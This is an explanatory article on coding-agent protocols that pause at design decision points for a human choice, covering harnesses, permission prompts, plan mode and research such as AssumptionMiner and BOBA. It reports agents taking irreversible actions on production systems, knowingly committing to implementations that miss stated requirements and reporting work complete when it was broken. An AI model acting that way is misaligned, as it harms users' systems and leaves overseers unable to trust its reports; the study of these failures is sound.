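# Coding agents that pause at decision points and let a human choose

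## What the protocol is

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a software task. A person types a request, often just a sentence or two, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours. The request leaves many questions open, such as where the program should keep its data, what should happen when a connection fails, and which existing behaviour has to survive. The agent can settle all of these itself and report back when the code runs. In a human-as-architect protocol, it instead stops at the questions that determine the program's design, sets out the possible answers with a recommendation, and waits for a person to decide before it builds that part.

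### The model, the harness and the loop

A coding agent has two main parts, the model and the harness. On its own, the model (Claude Fable 5, for example) can only take in and produce text. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, shows the model's questions to the user, and enforces pauses. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

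UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, traces a single step through these layers. The model requests a run of the project's tests. The harness checks whether its rules permit the command, then hands it to the operating system, which runs the tests. The result ("2 failed, 14 passed") goes back into the text that the model reads before it picks its next step. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and answers the user. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in Codex. One request can launch many commands. In the slides' example, a request to fix how a program handles empty searches launches six, while the user sees one exchange in the terminal.

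The agent makes a choice at every turn of the loop, and most of these choices are too small to raise with the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users to treat the agent like a capable colleague and let it work out which files to read and which commands to run. That is sensible for files and commands, but some choices that look like details commit the whole design to one approach, and the agent makes them just as quickly. When it makes such a choice without telling the user that there was one, it has made a silent assumption.

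### The five steps

Under the protocol the loop runs as usual until the agent reaches a decision point: a place where several options fit the request, the choice matters, and the available material does not settle it. Then:

1. The agent notices that it has reached a decision point.
2. It writes an option set, meaning the alternatives and what each would lead to, and usually marks one as recommended.
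3. It stops, and builds nothing that depends on the answer.
4. The human chooses one of the options or writes a different answer.
5. The agent records the choice and the reason for it, and continues.

An agent that finishes the job and then lists its assumptions has skipped the third step, because the human learns of them only after the code is written. The harness is responsible for the stop. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a pause mid-task that halts execution until an answer arrives, however long that takes. Users can weaken the stop by setting an optional timer of one, five or ten minutes on Claude Code's questions. When the time runs out, according to Anthropic, the agent proceeds on its own judgment. It is then working from an assumption again, though the user had a chance to see the question.

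The protocol includes a recording step because the model works from a limited amount of text. When a long session fills that space, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on can drop out. A new session starts without the old conversation. A choice that exists only in the chat may therefore be gone by the next day, and the agent will face the same question again with no sign that anyone answered it. A decision record is a lasting, editable note of what the human decided and why. *Human architectural authority in AI-assisted development* recommends the architecture decision record, a form that software teams already used before agents, which sets down the problem, the chosen approach, the alternatives and the consequences. The paper's worked example also lists the conditions under which the team should reopen the question.

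### A worked case: where the categories live

In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, Roland Leth (2026), an iOS developer, describes building an app called Reckon with a coding agent. The agent proposed keeping the user's list of categories in the app's settings. Settings are the obvious place for a short list, and the design works. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. The app's settings do not sync, so categories set up on a phone would not appear on a tablet. The list therefore moved into the data model, the app's main store of records.

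The move required three additional changes. The app needed soft deletes, which mark a record as deleted instead of erasing it, so that the other device can detect the deletion. It also needed a step that creates the starter categories the first time the app runs, and a way to identify the default category even after it is renamed.

Suppose the agent had made a silent assumption and written the code. The categories screen would work, the tests would pass, and the agent would report that the task was complete. The problem would first appear when somebody installed the app on a second device and found the list missing. The developer would then have to do all the work the data model required in the first place, and also move the lists that existing users had in their settings. Undoing and replacing code built on a wrong choice is called rework, and here the amount would have grown with every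 user who joined before the problem was found.

Under plan approval, the user reads a written plan before any code exists. The plan includes a line about storing categories in settings, and a careful reader can catch the problem there. But Leth finds that when he reviews a plan, he ends up editing what is already there and leaving the overall shape as the model set it in the first few seconds. He complains that considered and arbitrary choices arrive "in the same tone of voice", so the line about settings reads as well as the lines around it.

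Under the protocol, the agent would have stopped before writing either version and asked whether categories should follow the user from one device to another. Storing the list in app settings takes the least code but keeps it on one device. Storing it in the synced data model puts it on every device but requires soft deletes, a first-run step and a default that survives renaming. If the user picked the data model, the agent would note that people will use the app on two devices, then build that version.

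In Leth's account, though, the human noticed the choice and the agent did not. The agent proposed settings storage, and Leth thought to ask about devices because of past experience shipping apps that sync. An agent that misses a decision point won't write options for it, so adopting the protocol would not by itself have saved Reckon. Leth's remedy makes the human responsible for part of the first step: asking for options instead of a solution, asking about the tradeoffs, and stating the priorities before the work starts. The content of the options also matters. If the agent had offered "settings or data model?" without explaining what happens on a second device, the wrong answer would have been easy to give.

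### Permission prompts, plans, interruptions and reviews

The protocol differs from the controls people already use to approve and correct much of a coding agent's work, though the two are easy to confuse.

A permission prompt is a request to allow one action, such as running a command or editing a file. In Claude Code, permission prompts and clarifying questions (the questions an agent puts to the user to settle a decision point) halt the loop through the same mechanism, which may be why people confuse them. The user answers a permission prompt by allowing or refusing the action, perhaps with changes, and answers a clarifying question by choosing between designs. For the category list, the permission prompt would have been a request to edit a file, and "yes" would have been a good reply because the edit was harmless. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto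 mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

Turning off permission prompts can also lead the agent to ask fewer design questions. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model vets the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on them. Users who want the protocol in auto mode therefore have to ask for it.

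In plan approval, the human accepts a whole written plan before the agent writes any code. At the end of Claude Code's plan mode, the human can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning. Approval covers every choice in the plan, including those the agent never recognised as choices. Plan approval combines well with the protocol, because the agent can ask questions first and then write a plan based on the answers. Such clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode. UT Austin's slides warn that accepting a plan settles whether this is the right change to make, but not whether the finished code makes it.

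In an interruption, the human starts the exchange. Pressing Esc in Claude Code stops the agent at once, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as any running tool calls finish. Leth's unprompted question about two devices fits best here. Interruption depends on someone watching at the right moment and knowing what to look for. *Architect Mode*, a proposal for stricter planning, quotes a developer who watched the agent with a "finger basically hovering over the escape key". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most commonly because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. The same share wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among people who had interrupted over a misunderstanding, 66% wanted this, compared with 40% of those who had not. These figures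 are self-reported, but they suggest that much of the demand for pauses comes from people who are tired of having to interrupt the agent themselves.

Code review comes last, after the agent has written the code. The reviewer looks for faults in the diff, the list of changed lines. The diff for settings storage doesn't reveal the missing sync, because the code it shows is correct. The volume of code makes this worse. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Review is still needed under the protocol, because a human who chose the data model has to check that the agent built it properly, including soft deletes.

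### Where the idea comes from, and what people call it

Programs that decide when to ask are older than coding agents. In 1999, some researchers wanted software to act on the user's behalf, while others wanted better tools for users to act themselves. Horvitz's paper that year, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, argued for combining both in one interface. His test system, LookOut, read the e-mail a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the expected benefits and drawbacks, it did nothing, asked the user, or tried to fill in an appointment. One of Horvitz's twelve principles is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while taking into account the downside of bothering someone needlessly. LookOut had to determine whether the user wanted any help, whereas a coding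 agent already has its assignment and has to determine which of several results the user would want.

With the first AI coding tools, few design choices could go unnoticed, because code completion suggests a line or a few lines in the editor and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Tessl's *Coding Interfaces* traces the path from completions to a chat panel beside the code, then to a chat that edits the code, and then to agents that work in the background in the cloud. With each step, the programmer saw fewer of the choices being made. Plan modes made some of those choices visible again. Cline's *Why human intent matters more as AI capabilities grow* describes a Plan phase, in which the agent is meant to be as inquisitive as possible about what the human wants, followed by an Act phase, in which it works without interruption. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026) describes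 a separate question tool that shows options and blocks the agent's loop until the user answers.

Meanwhile, writers on programming had begun to describe the human's remaining role as architecture. *Augmented Coding* calls the human "the architect, not the typist". *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that 23 respondents thought agents were unsuitable for high-level planning, 13 thought they were suitable, and none said agents could replace human judgment. *Human architectural authority in AI-assisted development* argues that an agent can be left to write an internal helper function, but that a change to a public interface or a trust boundary needs an explicit human decision. A request to build a user authentication system, for example, leaves open where identity data is stored, which service checks it, and what happens when that service is down, so whoever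 accepts the code also accepts the agent's answers to those questions.

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* discusses a tempting shortcut, in which the human keeps the "why" of the software and leaves the "how" to agents. The category list shows that the two are hard to separate. Where to store the list sounds like a "how" question, but the choice determined whether people would find their categories on their other device.

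The label has no standard meaning. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a process close to the five steps under a different name. Its agent elicits decisions from the programmer, keeps them in an editable "Decision Bank", and links each one to code. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* uses a broader term that covers both reviewing a diff and approving an architectural approach. In *Workflow*, a September 2025 guide to using coding agents, "architect" is one of the model's roles. *Architect Mode* bans writing code until a rigorous planning phase is over.

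*Humans Architect The System, AI Writes The Code* (Stack, 2026) describes a workflow at Stack's five-person company that is quite different from the protocol, though the title sounds similar. Humans write the constraints in advance. One agent then proposes a plan and another attacks it, for up to five rounds, and a human arbitrates only if the agents cannot agree. A pull request (a proposed set of code changes) can be merged without human action once it has passed every automated gate. If both agents had found settings storage reasonable, and no written rule or test had covered a second device, the category list would have gone through without a human choosing anything.

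## What counts as a decision point

Disagreement between agents, which is what brings in a human at Stack, is a poor test of which choices need a person, because two agents can easily make the same bad guess. A better test looks at the choice itself, which is a decision point if four conditions hold:

1. More than one option fits the request.
2. The options differ in a way that someone will care about.
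3. Neither the code nor the instructions settle the matter.
4. The human has knowledge or authority that the agent lacks.

An agent that ignores any one of these will ask questions that waste the user's time.

### Applying the conditions

UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, another set of course slides, describes a small program that makes a good test case. It is a rate limiter, which caps how much each client can request from a service. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a fixed capacity. Each request requires some number of tokens. If the client has enough, the limiter allows the request and subtracts that number from the balance. Otherwise it denies the request and subtracts nothing.

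If the specification says that a denied request must not cost anything, only one option fits, and an agent that asked about it would be making the user repeat the specification. Sometimes no option fits. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strict latency target that conflicts with a requirement to encrypt every request, where nobody has said which takes priority. If no design can meet both as written, a human has to choose which one to relax.

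Other questions have several possible answers, but nobody cares which one is chosen. The limiter could keep its balances in either of two equally fast internal tables, and no caller would notice. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, an early 2026 version of the instructions for Codex's plan mode, encourages the agent to ask a lot but "never ask trivia". A choice can matter even if the person typing doesn't care about it, because it may affect developers whose programs call the limiter or whoever has to maintain it in two years.

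The Codex prompt also forbids questions that the agent could answer by exploring the project, such as where the code defines a particular data structure. Without that rule, the user ends up looking things up for the agent. Standing instructions can also settle a question. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, instructs its coding agent to preserve existing public interfaces unless the task requires a change, and to choose a reasonable implementation where the materials give no details. The first instruction settles a question, but the second only permits the agent to guess, so a team that copies it into its own instructions loses most of its decision points.

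Suppose the agent has to choose between two caching schemes and only speed matters. Both fit the request, and nothing in the project favours either. But the agent can build and time both, while the user can only guess, so asking would lead to a worse choice. Krentsel and colleagues reserve human judgment for decisions that require authority over what stakeholders want or depend on context the agent lacks.

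An agent may lack the knowledge to make a decision, or it may have the knowledge but lack the authority. Leth's case was a matter of knowledge, since he knew from experience that people would use his app on two devices. With the rate limiter, an agent may be able to list every consequence of admitting a request with a cost of zero, but the product team still decides what its callers get. The person using the agent may also lack that authority. For example, "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to a networking team and another to a billing team, and a developer on one team cannot settle it for the other. The example comes from Krentsel and colleagues, who leave open the question of whom to ask.

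As agents become more capable, they will need to ask fewer questions to fill gaps in their knowledge. Krentsel and colleagues expect agents to resolve common, well-documented gaps by themselves, leaving rare conditions and facts particular to one organisation. For example, a storage agent might learn how deletion normally works but still not know whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Agents will also still need to ask when they lack authority, because getting better at programming does not give an agent the right to set a company's refund policy.

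### Architecture and the cost of change

Long before coding agents, software teams had to decide which choices needed their most experienced people, and they called those choices architecture. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) recommends recording "architecturally significant" decisions, meaning those that affect a program's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or non-functional characteristics (qualities such as speed and reliability). The list is a good guide to which choices an agent should examine, but it is less useful for deciding when the agent should stop, since almost any change affects structure or dependencies a little.

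Fowler (2003), in *Who needs an architect?*, offers a sharper criterion from an exchange with the software researcher Ralph Johnson. Johnson described architecture as the decisions you *wish* you could get right early, rather than the decisions a team must make early. He added that you are not necessarily more likely to get them right than any others. Fowler reasons that people wish they could get these decisions right early because they perceive them as hard to change.

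By this criterion, a choice can stop being architectural. Teams commonly believed they had to get the database schema (the layout of the stored data) right early because it was hard to change, particularly after launch. On one of Fowler's projects, the database administrator Pramod Sadalage devised a way to change the schema and migrate the data easily. Fowler concluded that the schema was no longer architectural, and he welcomed the change. Johnson cautioned that developers can make any single aspect of software easy to change, but doing so adds a little complexity, and making everything easy to change makes the software very complex. A team therefore has to choose where it wants flexibility, and an agent cannot infer that choice from the code.

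Clemson University's *Determine Architecturally Significant Requirements*, an archived guideline, rates a requirement's benefit to stakeholders separately from its impact on the architecture. Either can be high when the other is low. Requirements with little benefit but a large impact deserve an agent's attention. For example, a user who adds "and it should work offline" to the end of a request may not care much about it, but it can commit the program to local storage, syncing and a way to merge conflicting edits. If the agent stops to explain this, the user may well drop the requirement.

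Judging significance takes experience. *Characterizing Architecturally Significant Requirements* (Chen, Babar and Nuseibeh, 2013) bases its framework on interviews with 90 practitioners. Johnson thought a component was significant simply "because the expert developers say so".

Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015 sorts decisions by how easily they can be reversed. One-way doors are consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, so they call for slow deliberation. Most decisions are two-way doors, which a small group can decide quickly because it can go back. The letter warns that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them timid and sluggish. A footnote adds that companies that habitually rush one-way decisions go extinct before they get large. A coding agent can make the first mistake by asking a human about every decision, and the second by never asking.

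Reversibility affects how much people will care about a difference, but it is not itself a fifth condition. Few people care about a mistake they can undo in a minute. Reversibility also affects what the agent can safely do when nobody is there to answer. In that case, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to reversible actions, such as work inside an isolated container with a saved snapshot, and require explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

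### Hard cases

A variable name is almost never a decision point. Code outside the function doesn't use it, the project's conventions usually settle the style, and the agent can rename it in seconds. Naming a field in the data that a service returns to its customers is different, because the customers' programs will refer to the field by that name and will break if it changes later.

Whether the choice of database is a decision point depends on the program. In Johnson's example, people who build enterprise applications regard storage as crucial and include the Oracle database in their first sketch of the architecture. A medical imaging application might also use Oracle, but nobody would regard it as architectural, because the hard part is analysing the images and only a small part of the program stores them. An instruction may also have settled the choice already, such as "We use PostgreSQL"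 in *Human architectural authority in AI-assisted development*, but that leaves the schema undecided. A schema makes some queries fast and others slow, and the team may know what it will want from the data next year when the agent does not.

A public interface, the part of a program that other programs call, is the clearest case for asking a human. The rate limiter's specification gives no rule for a cost of zero, a negative cost, or a cost above the limiter's capacity. In a test reported in UT Austin's slides, six agents (two running Claude Haiku, two Claude Sonnet, one Claude Opus and one GPT-5.5) each built the limiter from this specification and ran it on the same 22 events. All six builds admitted a request with a cost of zero. Five admitted a negative cost, and in four of those the client's balance rose above capacity. When a request cost 10 tokens and the capacity was 5, five of the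 six returned a finite retry time, although the request could never succeed.

The course's intended behaviour was to reject zero and negative costs and to mark the oversized request as never retryable. Six builds of one small program are weak evidence about agents in general, but they show that agreement among agents can come from shared habits. Comparing several agents' outputs would not have revealed the zero-cost question. Correcting the guess becomes a breaking change once other software relies on it. A scheduler that relies on the finite wait will keep queueing a request that can never fit.

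When a test and a piece of code contradict each other, the agent has evidence for both behaviours. Suppose the limiter admits zero-cost requests, but a test requires it to reject them. The agent can make the test pass by editing either one, but either edit removes the evidence that they disagreed. It should first check the project's history for an explanation. If the history shows that someone changed the behaviour on purpose and forgot the test, the agent can update the test and mention it. *Human architectural authority in AI-assisted development* similarly advises reconstructing missing rationale from the evidence rather than presenting a guess as an established requirement. If the history doesn't explain the contradiction, the human has to say which behaviour was intended.

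Two designs can also produce identical outputs and differ only in what they cost to maintain. A method that runs both versions and compares the results will find no difference to ask about. Users won't notice one either, at least at first. Fowler argues in *Software Architecture Guide* that poor architecture shows up later, when features arrive more slowly and with more defects, though he concedes that nobody can measure this objectively. The programmer James Shore, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), calculates that if a team with coding agents doubles both its output and the cost of maintaining each piece, its maintenance costs quadruple. Even if the cost per piece stays the same, the total doubles.

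Many of these cases still don't need a question. If one design is simply cleaner, or the project already has a way of doing the job, the agent should go with that. *Human architectural authority in AI-assisted development* describes a codebase that ended up with three approaches to data access and two conflicting authentication mechanisms within a few months, because engineers kept accepting implementations that worked. A question is worthwhile when there is a real tradeoff, such as between a quick version now and one that is easier to extend, and the answer depends on things the human knows: how long the program will be in use, who will maintain it, and what is likely to change.

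Some choices become visible only halfway through the work. In the UT Austin example, the human approves a policy of answering oversized requests with "never retry". While applying it, the agent checks the limiter's callers and finds a file, `batcher.py`, that relies on every denial having a finite retry time. Somebody now has to choose between staying compatible with that file and changing it. This conflict did not exist until the human approved the policy. The Codex prompt calls for a "decision complete" plan, one that leaves the implementer nothing to decide. That is a good aim, but planning cannot guarantee it. The stakes are higher when an agent builds a whole project. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that missing requirements can then affect the architecture, dependencies and public interfaces. In a repair to existing code, they usually affect only local behaviour.

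A few choices appear only after release. Krentsel and colleagues imagine an agent that has processed thousands of refunds under $100. They think it should escalate the first four-figure refund, because no earlier human judgment clearly covers it.

### The cheap-reversal objection

If architecture is whatever people find hard to change, less of a system should count as architecture when coding agents make changes easier. In May 2026, Willison described a conversation with someone whose company had just used agents to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that lets the two apps share most of their code. Willison asked why, given that agents also make it cheaper to maintain two separate apps. The person said that React Native now did everything they needed, and that they could port the apps back if the decision turned out to be wrong. Willison connected this to a remark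 by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto about Bun, a JavaScript tool that had moved from Zig to Rust. Hashimoto said that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in but increasingly are not.

The company in Willison's story only planned to port back if necessary, but Shopify has since done it. Shopify committed to React Native in 2020 and still planned to invest in it in January 2025. By September 2026, when Willison noted the change in *Native is now the future of mobile at Shopify* (2026), Shopify was returning to separate native apps, written in Swift for iPhones and Kotlin for Android. For the Shop app, one engineer at Shopify spent a week on a trial with coding agents, and then a core group of six built the foundations and main features. The rebuilt app reached the app stores 12 weeks after the proof of concept. When Shopify moved to React Native, it expected that rewriting its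 biggest apps from scratch would take years.

The objection is right about many choices. For example, an agent that stops to ask which language to use for an internal tool, when the team has no preference, is probably asking about a decision that can be reversed.

Shopify reports that its new app still had to keep existing users signed in, deliver their push notifications, and emit the analytics events that recommendations and other downstream systems relied on. According to Shopify, asking a model to convert all the code at once produced unmaintainable code, even with detailed specifications. For the Shopify app, a system called Helix divides each screen into small checkpoints, and a person must approve each one. The agents also had a working app to copy from, which a team reversing some other decision may not have.

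Amazon's 2024 shareholder letter describes a two-way door as one you can walk back through with "few (if any) ramifications". Making code easier to write does little to reduce ramifications outside the code, such as those for people who depend on a published interface. In the same migration, Shopify can stop using React Native in its own apps, but other people's apps still depend on FlashList, an open-source React Native library it maintains that has about two million downloads a week. Shopify is therefore still fixing critical compatibility problems in the library while it looks for someone to take over.

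*Database Decay and How to Avoid It* (Stonebraker, Deng and Brodie) describes how, when a business changes, the team designs a new schema and moves the old data into it. An agent can write the migration, and a system like Sadalage's can make it routine, but neither can recover information that the old schema never kept. If a shop's database overwrites a customer's address whenever they move, no later migration can recover the addresses that earlier orders were sent to.

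A wrong decision about a security rule can do harm before anyone tries to reverse it. *Human architectural authority in AI-assisted development* gives the example of an order service in which customers may read only their own orders. If an agent assumes that any signed-in customer may read any order, it can correct the rule in a minute once somebody notices, but the company still has to find out whose orders other customers have read and tell the people affected.

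## Silent assumptions and how they cause damage

The faulty order service would look fine at first. Customers sign in, open an order and see it, and the tests pass as long as every test customer reads their own order. Much smaller programs can have the same kind of problem. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a one-sentence request for a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical generated program has fewer than a dozen lines, but in writing it the model makes at least five choices that the request never mentioned. The program hashes passwords with MD5, an algorithm known to be broken, and issues session tokens that never expire. It also raises a bare exception after three failed logins, keeps sessions in memory, and finds users by scanning the whole list.

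A stronger model may well avoid MD5, which hardly anyone would defend. Keeping sessions in memory is a more instructive example, because whether it is acceptable depends on the program.

### How a guess becomes a foundation

The user didn't specify whether sessions should survive a restart. The model has to store them somewhere, and an empty in-memory dictionary takes one line of code. That line would look the same if the user had asked for in-memory storage, so someone reading the code can't tell whether it was a requirement or a guess.

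If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably log a user in and check that the token works within one process that never restarts, so they will pass. An agent that thought of testing a restart would probably have noticed the choice already. Wu calls the result "working-but-wrong" code and points out that repair methods driven by failing tests can't fix it, because no test fails.

Suppose the user then asks for a page that lists the devices they are logged in on, and later for a button that logs a device out. The agent builds both on the dictionary. When the company adds a second server, logins work or fail depending on which server receives the request. Moving sessions to a database now means changing three features instead of one.

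Agents also run commands, and a wrong guess about a command can cause immediate damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers cases where an instruction for operating a live system leaves out the operation, its target or its scope. For example, a request to clear out old test data may not name the database. The paper cites irreversible actions that several vendors' agents, including Replit, Cursor and Claude Code, took on production systems.

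Andrej Karpathy compares the mistakes agents make to those of a hasty junior developer, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Going by his impression as a heavy user rather than a count, he says the most common kind is that models "make wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them", as quoted in atmoio's *There is no skill in AI coding*.

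An agent can also notice a choice and still not mention it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent considers an implementation that meets a stated requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. That reason can be something the agent inferred and the task never stated. An agent told that sessions must survive a restart might consider a database, decide that this is only a demo, and use an in-memory dictionary anyway. This was never a decision point, because the instruction had already settled the matter. But the user still gets finished code with no mention of the choice, just as if the agent had overlooked it.

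### AssumptionMiner: listing what a model assumed

Wu's AssumptionMiner tries to make such choices visible after the code is written. It looks for implicit assumptions. Wu calls an assumption implicit if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code. Code counts as meaningfully different if it behaves differently on at least one permitted input. This standard is looser than the one for a decision point because it doesn't require anyone to care about the difference.

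The extraction has two phases within a single prompt. The program gives a model the original request and the generated code. The model first reasons through every design decision in the code that the request did not require, and names a realistic alternative to each. It then writes a record of each decision with a description, a category, the alternatives, a confidence score, a severity rating and the reason for the choice. Because the prompt takes finished code as its input, the recorded reason is an after-the-fact guess, even when the same model wrote the code. Wu, however, presents the assumptions as something the model produces along with the code.

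A second component links each record to the lines it governs by matching words in the record against the code's syntax tree. Developers see the records as cards beside the code. If they change a record, the tool rewrites only the linked lines.

Wu derived six categories of assumptions from 30 generated programs. For each category, the table gives the share of the benchmark's 180 tasks that contain at least one such assumption.

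| Category | What the model decided | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Which inputs to accept or check, such as whether a list may be empty | 86% |
| Error policy | How to signal a failure, such as by an exception or by returning False | 81% |
| Performance | Which algorithm or data structure to use, and what to cache | 76% |
| Data format | What to return, such as a number's position or the number itself | 75% |
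| Persistence | Where to keep data, and whether it outlives the program | 4% |
| Security | How to hash passwords and control access | 3% |

Persistence and security are the categories most likely to contain decision points, but assumptions of either kind are rare in Wu's 180 tasks. Wu took 150 of the tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and those 150 tasks contained none. All 13 examples come from the 30 tasks that Wu wrote, so the low percentages are weak evidence of how common these assumptions are in real projects.

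Every program contained at least two assumptions, with an average of 3.8 in fewer than eleven lines of code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compiled the reference list of assumptions using the same extraction prompt. Two developers, one of them Wu, then checked the 111 entries for the 30 new tasks and agreed that 110 were genuine. They judged only the listed entries, so their check doesn't measure how many assumptions GPT-4o missed.

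Wu measures accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the tool's findings that are correct with the share of the reference list that it finds. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when a finding only had to fall into the same category as an entry on the list. Under that test, a tool could get credit for naming the wrong error-handling choice. When the finding also had to describe the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. A simpler method that reads the code's comments scored 0.225 on the looser test and 0.079 on the stricter one. GPT-4o scored higher than the open models on both, at 0.884 and 0.806, but Wu was comparing it with GPT-4o's own list.

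Some of the tool's mistakes would matter to a user. It missed that an empty dictionary was a decision to keep users in memory, and it reported that tokens expire after an hour when the code had no expiry.

On the 30 new tasks, the two-phase prompt scored 0.59 against the reference list. In a preliminary test, Wu instead asked the model which questions it would ask before coding, and those questions scored 0.37. Wu attributes the gap to the fact that questions asked in advance concern what might matter, while the list concerns what the model actually decided. If this holds on larger programs, an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss many of the choices it later makes.

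Correcting an assumption proved harder than finding it. After Wu changed one assumption per program and had the tool rewrite the linked lines, 83% of the programs still compiled, whereas rewriting the whole function always produced code that compiled. Most failures occurred because one choice depended on another. For instance, replacing MD5 with the stronger algorithm bcrypt could leave behind error handling that belonged to the old hashing code. Wu did not run functional tests on the revised programs or study whether the records help developers decide. All the evidence comes from short Python functions, where a developer could read every line.

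### Built on Broken Assumptions: what happens to later work

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) study what happens when an agent keeps building on its own mistakes. The assumption in the title is that the project's existing code is correct. Their written requests are meant to be complete, so most of the errors they measure did not begin with a question the request left open.

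Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests, reconstructed from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the first request, edits the code and declares the work done. Hidden tests then grade the result, but the agent does not see the grade. The process repeats for each later request, in a new conversation that starts with the code the agent left behind. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra; GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash; and Kimi K3.

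On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with every test passing, ranging from 39% for Opus 4.8 to 67% for Opus 5.5. Cuadron and Gupta contrast this with a 95% success rate on requests taken one at a time. These figures alone don't show that one error causes another. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all twenty would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the 39% of chains in which nothing went wrong at any point.

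To isolate the effect of undetected mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta had each of three models retry requests that had followed one of its own, this time starting from the human developers' code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of these requests when building on its own mistake and 5.6% when building on the developers' code. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 28.5% and 13.5%. Fable 5 failed more often on the developers' code (21.8%, compared with 13.1%), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the earlier work had passed its tests, every model did nearly as well on agent-written code as on human-written code, with a gap of less than four percentage points, so the trouble was not that an agent had written the earlier code.

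The agents rarely found the mistakes later. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. The agents' own testing didn't give much warning either. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet submissions that followed a passing run missed the hidden requirements 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. A user can therefore learn little about the remaining mistakes from the fact that all tests pass, although the tests may still help the agent fix other mistakes before it submits. Asking another model to review the work didn't solve the problem, since the models judged correctly whether an implementation was right 53% of the time.

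One of the traced cases is a silent assumption in the full sense. In Cleo, a library for building command-line programs, Request 8 added three decorators, which are markers placed above a function to register it as a command or describe its inputs. Two of them were meant to describe inputs, but either one, used alone, also registered a command. Request 9 asked for the three to work together on one function and didn't mention what should happen to a decorator used alone. GPT-5.6 checked the project's history and found that it had added the decorators itself in the latest commit. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. Its tests of the combined form passed, and it reported that the work was complete. However, a decorator used alone no longer registered anything, and this remained broken until the end of the chain. Five of the other models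 passed the same request at the first attempt. A standing instruction to preserve existing behaviour would have been enough here, without a question to the user.

In another case, Fable 5 found two old tests that expected a colon in some output. Request 2 had specified output without the colon, but the agent no longer had that conversation. It assumed the tests were right and added the colon, which undid part of two earlier requests, then reported that all 87 tests passed. The benchmark contributed to this mistake by hiding the updated tests and leaving the outdated ones in the project. Real projects contain outdated tests too, and with a decision record from request 2, the agent would have known that these tests were outdated.

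Cuadron and Gupta also had models label the causes of 4,787 failures, but the labels can't show how many began with a guess. Unverified assumptions account for 19% of failures in one count, while in another they are part of a miscellaneous group that makes up 4% in total.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59% when the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work before the next request. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on verified code, though the mistakes that agents repaired may have been the easier ones.

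### The case for sensible defaults

Wu's programs contain roughly one assumption for every three lines of code. An agent that asked about each one would be too tedious to use, and users would leave most of the choices to the agent anyway. People who type a one-sentence request often leave the rest unspecified on purpose. Many of the model's choices will also be right, because defaults usually become common for good reasons.

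An agent can also infer much of what the user wants without asking. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, had annotators read 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening request left out something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions. They considered everything that came before the message adding each requirement, including errors and results from the agent's own work, so the share an agent could have inferred at the outset is probably smaller. The other 48% had to come from the user.

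Liu and colleagues' main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The agent needed to read the logs to find this out, because the owner didn't know it and asking them how the module should work would not have helped.

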